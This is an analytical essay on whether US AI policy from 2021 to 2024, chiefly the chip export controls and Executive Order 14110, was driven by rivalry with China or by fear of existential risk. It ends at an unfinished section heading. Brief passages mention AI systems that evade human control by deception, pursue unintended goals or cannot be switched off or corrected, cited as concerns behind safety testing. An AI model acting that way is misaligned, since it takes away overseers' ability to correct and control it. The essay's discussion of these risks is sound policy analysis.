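# What drove United States AI policy from 2021 to 2024: competition with China or concern about existential risk

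## The policies in dispute and what counts as driving them

Between 2021 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration made two major changes to artificial intelligence (AI) policy. It cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it set the first federal reporting and testing rules for the most capable AI models.

Observers disagree about what drove these policies. The competition explanation is that they came from military and economic rivalry with China. The existential-risk explanation is that the push came from people who feared AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, many of whom had ties to the effective altruism movement. The combined explanation is that the policies came mostly from officials' belief that very powerful AI would arrive soon, which made them fear both a Chinese lead and unsafe systems.

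Part of this disagreement is about facts. Part of it comes from the word "drove", which people use for at least four different things.

### The record, 2022 to January 2025

- 9 August 2022: Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training. The White House, in *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains* (2022), gave jobs, supply chains and countering China all as reasons.
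- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies promised to test their AI systems before release and to guard them against theft, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
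- 17 October 2023: BIS widened the range of restricted chips and closed routes around the controls, such as buying through a foreign subsidiary, as it explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies.
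- 1 November 2023: The administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a date that the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) records. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave the institute the job of evaluating the most advanced models.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI and the AI Safety Institute to test it.
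- 2 December 2024: BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).
- 13 January 2025: A week before leaving office, the administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip licensing to most of the world and set a quota for many countries. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

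Of the policies on the list, Congress passed only the CHIPS Act. The rest came from the president, his agencies or, in July 2023, the companies, so a later president could drop them without a vote in Congress.

The CHIPS Act is also the least specific to AI, since it pays for car chips, wireless networks and science education too. It belongs in the record because officials saw it as a complement to the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on interviews with 33 former officials, quotes the head of BIS describing his bureau's work as an impediment to China and the act as the way to "make us run faster".

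### The basic terms

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a particular item to a particular country or buyer. BIS keeps one list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of buyers who face extra restrictions. Where BIS sets a "presumption of denial", an exporter may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. In 2022 the White House put the American share of world chip production at about 10 percent, and at zero for the most advanced chips, so controls that covered only American factories would have little effect. The government therefore also relies on the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology.

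Chips matter to AI policy because they supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Researchers have measured regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in how models improve as compute, data and model size grow. If these patterns hold, a government that controls compute has some control over who can build the best models. This approach is called compute governance, and part of its appeal is that chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, so customs officers can stop them at a border more easily than they could stop an idea. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the AI Diffusion Framework covered some weights as well as chips.

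Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and people in the industry often describe it more loosely. In January 2025, Time magazine described it as technology that could do economically valuable work and make scientific discoveries by itself. The same article reported a view then common among some US officials that the first superpower to reach AGI was likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that rivals could no longer resist.

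In the debate over AI, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. The worry is usually about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people cannot switch off or correct. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that directs money and careers to wherever its members think they will do the most good. AI risk is one of its priorities, alongside global health and animal welfare. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Longtermists give extinction special weight because it would prevent every later generation from existing.

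People often hold these three ideas together, but none of them requires the others. Someone with no interest in the far future can still fear extinction because it would kill everybody now alive, and many effective altruists spend their careers on malaria. An official's connections to effective altruism therefore don't show that the official wrote a rule to prevent extinction.

A China hawk is someone who favours a hard line towards China on trade, technology, military matters or all of them. Both Biden's staff and Donald Trump's included China hawks. Hawks may have different reasons for their position, such as worry about an invasion of Taiwan, subsidised competitors or China getting to AGI first.

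### Four meanings of "drove"

People who say that a motive drove a policy may mean that it privately motivated the drafters, that the government gave it as the reason when announcing the policy, or that it persuaded those with the power to refuse, such as a cabinet secretary or the president. They may also mean that the policy would not have existed without it.

The reasons for drafting a policy, justifying it publicly, approving it and issuing it at a particular time can all differ, as an invented case shows. Suppose a government requires a licence to export cooling systems for very large data centres to a rival country. The three officials who drafted the rule think that AI systems trained in such data centres might escape human control, and they want fewer places where anyone can train them. The government's announcement mentions only missile design. The finance minister, who must sign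 the rule, cares little about missiles and has never thought about runaway AI, but signs after learning that the rival's subsidised firms are copying the cooling systems and ruining a domestic manufacturer. Even then, the government doesn't issue the rule for a year. It does so after the rival seizes a merchant ship and the president wants something to announce within days.

Fear of uncontrolled AI, military rivalry, trade or a ship drove this rule, depending on which of the four meanings of "drove" is used. The ship was also only one of several necessary causes. The rule needed the drafters, who had a text ready, and the trade argument, without which the minister would have refused.

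The case changes if the defence ministry has an identical draft, written with missiles in mind, and would have put it forward if the three officials had not. The officials' fear of runaway AI is still sincere and still their motive for writing the rule, but it is no longer a necessary cause, because the rule would have existed without it. Even good evidence about what drafters believed cannot show whether their fear was necessary, because that depends on who else wanted the same rule and whether they could have got it.

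The motives behind the real October 2022 controls similarly differed from the public justification, according to what former officials told Chivvis and Hsia. Staff at the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy, saw chip restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI. They assumed that AI capabilities would grow steeply with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. In public, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited advanced weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

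The Treasury resisted the rule. Its officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, and the commerce secretary, whose department would issue the rule, tended to agree. Biden sided with the hard-liners because he thought the United States should not give China technology that could endanger American lives, a simpler reason than any theory of AGI. The timing was partly due to China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. One official said the episode "enabled us to pull the trigger".

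The United States would probably have adopted the controls without the Taiwan episode, however. Senior officials had approved the underlying strategy in the summer of 2021, and a first plan was ready by the end of that year. China's exercises help explain why the rule came out in October 2022 much more than why it existed at all. Fear of extinction does not appear in this account under any of the four meanings. AGI appears only in the reasoning of the staff who pushed for the controls, and that fits the combined explanation and the competition explanation equally well.

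### Three kinds of evidence

The texts of the policies are the easiest evidence to check, and they bear most directly on the public reason. Their main weakness is that officials write them for a purpose, often a legal one. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it describes its powers under that law as serving "national security and foreign policy reasons". An official who wanted the controls because of runaway AI would still have had to defend them in those terms, so the absence of the word "extinction" from an export rule proves little. A text is stronger evidence where the drafters included something they could have left out. Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes evading human control by deception in its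 definition of a dangerous model, though the drafters could have stopped at weapons and hacking. The public record also has gaps, such as the classified annex to the 2024 national security memorandum.

Evidence about people covers where officials worked before, who paid for that work, and what they have said since. It comes closest to showing the drafters' motives, but it is also the easiest to over-read. Someone who worked at an institute may share its funder's views, or may just have wanted the job. In interviews, officials may flatter themselves, and Chivvis and Hsia warn of the "self-descriptions, and perhaps self-aggrandizements" of the people they spoke to. By the time their study came out in March 2026, talk of a race to AGI was also commonplace in Washington, so a former official could easily remember a 2021 decision as more far-sighted about AGI than it was.

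Each policy's fate under the next president is another kind of evidence, closer to an experiment. A policy that rivalry with China was enough to sustain should have survived under an administration full of China hawks, while one that depended on people who feared extinction should have faded once they left. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, followed the first line of reasoning in January 2025, when he told Time that the incoming Trump administration would quite likely find the AI Diffusion Framework appealing.

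The change of president is a poor test of what drove these policies, because much else changed at the same time. Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, was already attacking the framework and praising Trump in the same statement, and if lobbying ends a policy, its repeal reveals little about why officials wrote it. A new president may also cancel a predecessor's work wholesale. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, along with many other Biden measures; a note in the U.S. Code lists the revocation at paragraph (ggg). A successor can also keep a policy for his own reasons, so its survival shows that some motive was enough to keep it, but not that the same motive led to its adoption.

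### Where the two motives overlap and where they part

One person can hold both motives. An official who expects AGI within a few years has reason to fear both that China will get it first and that nobody will be able to control it. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House both warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and, a few pages later, assigned the AI Safety Institute to test models for several risks, including "system autonomy". In such a case, it may be a mistake to ask which motive was the real one.

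The two concerns sometimes favor different policies, and those cases are more useful for judging which one drove policy. A person who mainly fears extinction might hesitate to cut China off from chips, for fear that a bitter race would tempt both sides to skimp on safety. A China hawk might oppose safety tests for American models because they slow down the American side. So hawks would have written roughly the same chip controls on their own, but they had less reason to ask American companies whether their models could escape human control.

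For this reason, the answer may differ between the chip controls and the domestic rules. The domestic rules also had purposes other than competing with China or preventing extinction, and these account for much of Executive Order 14110. Safety and security make up one of the order's eight principles, and the others include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy.

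## The case that competition with China drove the policy

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the news magazine The Wire China in March 2026 that he had taken office in 2021 with two premises. One was that China was determined to overtake the United States as the world's leading economic, technological, military and diplomatic power. The other was that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the contest went. He said he therefore wanted to compete hard, especially in technology, without letting the competition turn into a war.

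Sullivan gave that account five years later, but his speeches at the time made similar points. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, Sullivan (2021) told a technology conference that the United States had held more than 35 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 but had since lost two-thirds of that share, along with the ability to make the most advanced chips. He wanted export controls ready for "intense technology competition". He mentioned AI mostly as something that autocracies use for surveillance and disinformation.

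The most quoted speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (Sullivan, 2022), was given on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls. The United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chips, each generation being a step towards smaller and faster circuits. Sullivan said that this approach no longer suited the times. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced processing and memory chips. He said three families of technology mattered most: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. AI was one item in the computing family, alongside chips and quantum computers.

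Sullivan's other slogan, "small yard, high fence", sounds milder. It means strictly restricting a few technologies with serious military uses and leaving other trade alone. China could still buy chips for games and consumer electronics, but not the best chipmaking tools or the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train AI. The two slogans are compatible if the United States sought the largest possible lead only in the restricted technologies.

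In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, Schneider asked what had kept the "yard" of restricted technologies small. Sullivan named the risk of Chinese retaliation, a wish to separate security from ordinary commerce, and the need to bring along allies, companies and an internally divided government. He also recalled rejecting a technologist's proposal for a "big yard, high fence" that would cover older chips too. If the aim had been to hold back the Chinese economy in general, older chips would have been an obvious target, since cars and household goods use them.

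### What the first Trump administration had already done

Sullivan credits Trump's first administration with pioneering this approach when it stopped China from getting extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the circuit patterns on the most advanced chips.

A September 2025 history in The Wire China, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how the Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in 2019. The listing did much less damage than officials had promised. Greg Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recalls companies arguing that anything they shipped from outside the United States was not an American export. So in 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. It also put SMIC,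 China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's best machines.

The 2020 rule is worth going through slowly, because the October 2022 controls reuse it. Suppose Huawei designs a phone chip and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it. Neither company is American, and the chip never enters the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei*, a law firm's guide, and the official summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) together give three tests:

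1. The factory uses equipment that is essential to producing the chip and is either American or itself the direct product of particular American technology or software.
2. The chip's design comes from software or technology that Huawei provided.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to Huawei or to an affiliate whose Entity List entry carries a special mark, "footnote 1".

If all three hold, the chip falls under American export regulations, and the Taiwanese factory needs an American licence to deliver it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special Direct Product Rule for Huawei* (2020) explains that a chip can also fall under the regulations separately, as the direct product of American technology or software. This can apply when Huawei develops a chip with American design software, whatever machines the factory has. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the rule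 again in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which also ended a temporary licence for dealings with Huawei.

The rule works because nobody can make advanced chips without American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology at Biden's National Security Council, made this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. Five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. To escape American jurisdiction, a factory would have to replace tools that no one else sells.

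McGuire describes the Biden team's step as an expansion of the same tool. The Trump administration had barred one company from getting any chips, and the Biden administration barred a whole country from getting certain types. The restrictions now depended on where the buyer was and how powerful the chip was, rather than on who the buyer was.

All this strengthens the competition explanation considerably. By January 2021 the legal device was in use, officials had identified lithography as a choke point, and China was the target. Those officials were worried about Huawei's 5G networks and China's chip industry, so anyone who attributes the later policy to fear of extinction has to explain what that fear added. Still, denying China the chips that train AI was a much broader policy than cutting off one telecoms company.

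### The commission's report of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to study how AI could strengthen American security, and McGuire led research there before he joined the White House. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, is a good guide to what people concerned about rivalry with China thought the government should do about chips.

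NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and an older type, argon fluoride immersion machines, that can make chips of the 16-nanometre generation and below. The goal was to stay two generations ahead of China. According to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the recommendation would have made an existing practice official policy. The White House's supply-chain reviews of June 2021 also favoured controls on chipmaking equipment, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted.

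The commission was much more cautious about restricting chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably substantially damage the American industry and could leave the country less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that sellers report sales to China and certify that buyers would not use the chips for mass surveillance.

The October 2022 controls restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China and imposed a near-total ban on selling it the best AI chips. The tool restrictions follow from advice that an official commission had given in public a year and a half earlier, for openly competitive reasons. The chip ban does not follow from the commission's advice, which was only to require paperwork for those chips.

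### Whether the controls make sense without AGI

Two of the people who worked on the controls deny that they were a bet on AGI, as critics often say. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the administration had justified them by citing nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling", the heavy computation behind making and breaking codes. The same chips do both jobs. McGuire, who also worked on the controls, says some of his colleagues were certain that AI would keep improving with more computing power, while he thought it a strong possibility. They all agreed that the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what".

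"No matter what" is a strong claim, because it means the controls are better than the alternative however the technology develops. A small table is enough to test it.

| | AI compute turns out to matter greatly | AI compute turns out to matter only moderately |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict the chips** | China trains fewer and weaker systems; American firms lose sales; China works harder on its own chips | China has less computing for weapons design and codebreaking; American firms lose sales; China works harder on its own chips |
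| **Keep selling** | China can build AI data centres to rival American ones; American firms keep the sales | China's military gains somewhat; American firms keep the sales, and China stays dependent on them |

McGuire estimates that even on the most generous assumptions, Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's, and by Huawei's own plans that gap will grow to about seventeen times in two years. Chinese AI companies say that a shortage of computing power holds them back.

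The benefit is smaller than those figures suggest, because Chinese companies can get around the export controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and McGuire concedes that a Chinese company may legally train its models on American cloud services. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him, put the best Chinese models only three to six months behind. Still, if compute matters greatly, selling China as much as it wanted would probably not have left the United States better off in the competition.

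Lost sales do little to change this. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, according to The Wire China, but Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled. For part of that time, Nvidia sold China modified chips that met the 2022 limits, until the Commerce Department banned those too. If AI compute matters greatly, other customers will buy the chips that China cannot, and American AI companies now complain that they cannot get enough.

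A more serious drawback is that Chinese products replace American ones, since a ban on imports gives Chinese firms a protected market. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American chipmaking tools. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the policy and not a strong source, reports in *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before.

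China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese* traces the effort to a 2006 national plan and reports that Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before Biden's controls. Critics can fairly blame the controls only for the extra substitution they caused, which nobody has measured well.

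The claim is harder to defend in the second column, where AI compute matters only moderately. The benefit then has to come from weapons design and codebreaking, but a weapons laboratory does not need hundreds of thousands of chips. It can use older or smuggled ones, and a government will give its military priority. The costs would also be higher. Without an AI boom elsewhere, Nvidia would have no other buyers waiting, so each lost sale to China would reduce its revenue. China would still build up its own suppliers, which would later compete with American firms.

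Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes roughly this case, arguing that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while cutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article also claimed that AI progress had plateaued, which the models released later in 2026 contradict. That weakens its advice for today but not the conditional argument, which is about how valuable the controls were to someone who did not know in 2022 whether superintelligence was near.

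So the policy probably does not win in both columns. It doesn't need to. Suppose the controls gain the United States an amount G if compute matters greatly and cost it an amount C if it matters only moderately. With a probability p that compute matters greatly, they pay off on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (G + C).

If the gain is ten times the loss, p has to be above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who called strong AI progress "a strong possibility", as McGuire says he did, put p well above that. McGuire and Buchanan are right that the controls could be justified without a confident forecast of AGI, but there had to be a reasonable chance that AI would become very important to military and economic power. A China hawk who thought AI was mostly hype would have had much less reason to want the controls.

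The two men's argument also warrants some caution because both were speaking in 2025 or later, after critics had attacked the controls as a product of AGI fever. By then, a defence that didn't depend on AGI was more useful. Buchanan says in the same interview that he had arrived at the White House convinced that AI would keep improving as computing power grew, though this doesn't establish what he and his colleagues expected about AGI. Their argument shows that rivalry could have been reason enough for the policy, but not that it was their actual reason.

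### Why the largest possible lead, and why AI chips

The main objection to the competition explanation is that the United States had been China's rival for years before the policy changed, so rivalry alone can't explain the change. For years, the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chip technology. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the government required licences for a list of chip technologies and then approved most of the applications. In 2022, the government decided that a fixed lead was not enough and aimed its new policy at the chips that train AI.

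Those who favour the competition explanation can answer that the change was less sudden than it looked. By The Wire China's account, Biden's incoming team had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment during the transition, and he had approved the full package by early 2022. Officials then wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production.

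Russia also changed how officials thought about export controls. According to two people familiar with the matter, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States should not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. The United States did so after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In his September speech, Sullivan cited the result as proof that controls could not only prevent harm but also "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their armies over time. An official who believes that has a reason unrelated to AI to want tighter controls on China.

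An official who wanted to slow Chinese AI for purely military reasons would also have chosen to restrict hardware. A week before the rule came out, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, described how the administration picked its targets, in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). It looked for technologies that other countries would need years to copy and that foreign firms could not supply in America's place. Advanced chips and chipmaking tools meet both criteria, but AI software does not, and the commission had already judged that controls on algorithms would probably fail.

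There is a further point about quantity, which I think is the best part of the reply.

A two-generation gap limits the quality of each chip, which is enough if the concern is a missile that uses one chip. But training an AI model takes thousands of chips working together, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more. Once officials cared about total computing power, the old rule no longer met their goal. Saif Khan, who helped design the controls, made the same argument in 2025 about a proposal to sell China a weakened version of Nvidia's newest chip, saying that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

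The reply mostly succeeds, but it depends on officials having believed that total computing power would decide who led in AI, and that leading would matter a great deal. Sullivan says they did believe this, "even in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT". Few others in Washington did, and Buchanan describes the importance of computing power as a hypothesis he held in 2021 but "couldn't prove to anyone". The commission shared the administration's view of China but stopped well short of a ban on AI chips. Rivalry explains why the government wanted a lead and acted against China, but officials chose the scope of the restrictions because of their belief about computing power.

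People who accept the competition explanation also disagree about whether the competition was military or economic. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, calls the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the Chinese army will get the computing it needs regardless of the controls, which are really about ordinary business and consumer uses of AI. He has a point about the army's needs. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition generally, but asked for a scalpel on the chip controls.

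But Ball's reading does not fit well with who supported and who opposed the 2022 controls. Nvidia and the American toolmakers lobbied against the restrictions. In 2023 the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as one that the new rules were meant to stop, but the White House and three other agencies refused. If the government had been using the controls mainly to help American business, more American businesses would have supported them.

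The administration's decision not to seek a partnership with China on AI separates rivalry from fear of AI itself more clearly than the evidence above. Mallaby suggested to McGuire that the administration could have treated the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states as the greater threat, and asked China to help contain it. Cutting off China's chips made such a partnership much harder. McGuire answered that officials had considered the idea, which he associated with the AI safety community, and rejected it. They doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, and they thought a world in which the two countries managed AI jointly would be "profoundly more risky" than one with a large American lead. These reasons concern China's intentions and America's advantage, and a China hawk would give the same ones, though someone who feared extinction above all might have reached the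 same conclusion if they trusted China as little as McGuire did.

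## The case that existential-risk concern drove the policy

McGuire says the AI safety community lost the argument over China inside the Biden White House, but some of the policy's critics think it won. These critics make two separate accusations and often treat them as one.

Some critics blame effective altruists for the hard line on China, above all the October 2022 chip controls. Jacob Davis, who writes for the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues this, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes a milder form of the argument. Other critics blame effective altruists for the domestic safety rules, meaning Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute. This version is popular on the American right, among investors such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen and in conservative magazines.

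A person can accept either accusation without the other. Davis and Sacks also attribute nearly opposite aims to effective altruists. Davis blames them for pushing the United States into an AI race with China, while Sacks blames them for holding the country back in it.

### Davis's case about the chip controls

Davis first made his case in May 2023, in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. He wrote that public documents showed that longtermists had been "key players" in the chip controls, which many commentators had attributed to protectionism and ordinary hostility to China. He said their motive was fear of advanced AI "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". Longtermists do worry about this, because a dictatorship with overwhelming AI might never lose power. But this worry is different from the fear of AI that nobody can control, and much closer to what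 a China hawk believes.

Most of his evidence concerns who asked for controls before Biden's officials wrote them. Carrick Flynn recommended tighter controls in a CSET brief in February 2020. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. Jason Matheny, who had also worked at FHI and later led CSET, told a House committee in September 2020 that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Saif Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would "ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". Matheny and Khan joined the White House that year.

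In February 2024, Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*. He said that by every indication CSET had "carefully directed" the controls, and he stressed that its money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism. A year later, *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (Davis 2025) called the group a "clique" and accused it of betting on the wrong resource. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just matched American models on several tests with what Davis put at a tenth of the computing power. That criticism is about whether the controls worked, which doesn't show what motivated them. Davis also mentions a CSET analyst, Jack Corrigan, who argued in December 2024 against relying so heavily on compute. Davis treats this as CSET hedging, but he also reports that Corrigan had been pressing for investment in talent since 2021, so CSET's analysts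 may simply have disagreed with each other.

The documents show less about motive than Davis claims. In his 2023 article, he presents Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow and former Commerce Department official, as a witness to what the drafters wanted. But in the testimony Davis quotes, Wolf explains only that the Bureau of Industry and Security avoided one of its legal powers because it wanted to publish the rule without first asking for public comments. Davis also cites the rule's stated reasons, such as China's use of supercomputers to design hypersonic missiles, and thinks the language could have come straight from a CSET paper. Perhaps it could, but the Pentagon worried about hypersonic missiles for years without longtermist influence.

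In March 2021, when Biden's team was already working on controls, the commission on AI advised the United States to stay two generations ahead of China. Davis also misdates this advice to 2019. He does show that people at CSET asked for controls early and were well placed to get them.

### Where compute governance came from

Triolo offers something that Davis lacks, an account of how an idea about AI safety could have turned into a trade policy. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), he traces the controls to two sources. One is compute governance. The other is Washington's growing taste for "choke point technologies", goods that a rival needs and cannot easily make. Compute governance, he says, reached the White House in these steps:

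1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led FHI, indirectly planted the idea in his early papers, and a 2018 report on the misuse of AI highlighted compute as a key factor.
2. In 2021 and 2022, concern about anyone misusing AI turned into concern about China, both as an authoritarian state that might misuse it and as a country that might reach AGI first.
3. Former CSET staff in the government shaped Sullivan's thinking. Sullivan linked compute to national security in a speech in autumn 2022, and the chip controls followed.

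Triolo cites Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which is mainly about whether AI developers should publish their code and research. Bostrom discusses computing power because it would matter more if everyone had the same algorithms. He observed that it was "somewhat possible for governments to control", but he proposed no restrictions on chips. In a passage that Triolo quotes in a footnote, Bostrom thought a company or small group was more likely to pull far ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by owning most of the world's computing power. Triolo also presents the line that AI is too important to leave to programmers and chief executives as Bostrom's own warning, but Bostrom was describing what supporters of direct democracy might say.

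*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, was a joint product of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a similar centre at Cambridge, OpenAI, a defence think tank and a digital rights group. Its appendix compares computing hardware to the fissile material and chemical plants that inspectors monitor under arms treaties. The report suggests a database of where the world's computing power is, which would be useful if governments later wanted "enforceable limitations on how hardware could be used". It also describes a hypothetical chip that would stop anyone from copying a trained model without deleting the original, so that nobody could multiply a dangerous system.

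These are precursors of compute governance, but the authors raise them as questions for research. None of their four recommendations concerns export controls or any other aspect of hardware. They want policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, for instance, and they warn against measures that impede research without bringing comparable benefits. They also ask whether tracking the world's computing power might encourage wasteful "racing" to have the most of it.

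The focus on China also began earlier than Triolo says. The 2018 report already discussed authoritarian states at length, and by 2020 people at CSET were recommending chip controls aimed at China. So it does not appear that a plan to stop terrorists was redirected at China once Biden took office.

Triolo's last step has a timing problem, because senior officials had approved the strategy behind the controls more than a year before the speech he calls a key prerequisite.

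Even so, Triolo's account suggests that the belief about total computing power that led officials to ban AI chips may have come from effective altruists. Few people in Washington held it in 2021, when effective altruists were already writing about compute at length. The *Semiconductors* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists a four-part series on compute and "transformative AI" from around that year.

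If officials took this belief about what makes AI powerful from AI safety researchers, then those researchers did shape the policy. But an official could hold the belief without fearing extinction. Researchers in the field treat compute as a tool with several uses. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), from a research centre that began at FHI, lists limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other countries as separate goals that governments pursue with compute.

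### Why the same fear can favour or oppose the controls

Bostrom's 2017 paper contains an argument that could lead to chip controls, though Triolo doesn't mention it. Suppose a developer has built a very powerful AI and needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If the nearest rival is three months behind, stopping for that long gives the lead to someone who may be less careful. If the rival is a year behind, the developer can stop, finish the work and still be six months ahead. Bostrom thought that a coalition with a sizeable lead "in technology or computing power" could also stay ahead while using safety measures that made its AI slower or weaker.

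Someone who fears extinction from AI can argue for chip controls on several grounds. The controls leave fewer developers close to the most advanced AI, and Bostrom pointed out that the more developers there are, the harder it is for all of them to agree not to neglect safety. The controls also give researchers more time to work on safety. And a government that has learned to track and license chips could later use the same methods to control any developer, including those in its own country.

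The case has a gap, though, because controls on China don't give any American company a lead over the others. If OpenAI's closest rival is another company in San Francisco, neither can stop for six months, however far behind China is. The United States can use its lead only if something restrains American companies too. So someone who wanted chip controls out of fear of extinction, unlike a China hawk, would also have a strong reason to want domestic safety rules.

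Another person with the same fear can reject the controls because the controls may convince China that it is in a race and make it spend more to catch up. Bostrom argued that rivals who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. A country that has just lost access to the best chips will not expect to share in those benefits. Triolo opposes the controls partly on these grounds. He argues that no worldwide safety rules can work without China and that American policy has made its participation less likely. He also fears that a government that believed its rival was close to AGI might attack data centres, or that China might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

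Dario Amodei has made both the safety argument and the competition argument. He runs Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 with a safety-focused mission and early funding from prominent effective altruists. The Cairo Review essay quotes him warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In late 2024 he urged democracies to block or delay their adversaries' access to chips.

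### How effective altruists received the news

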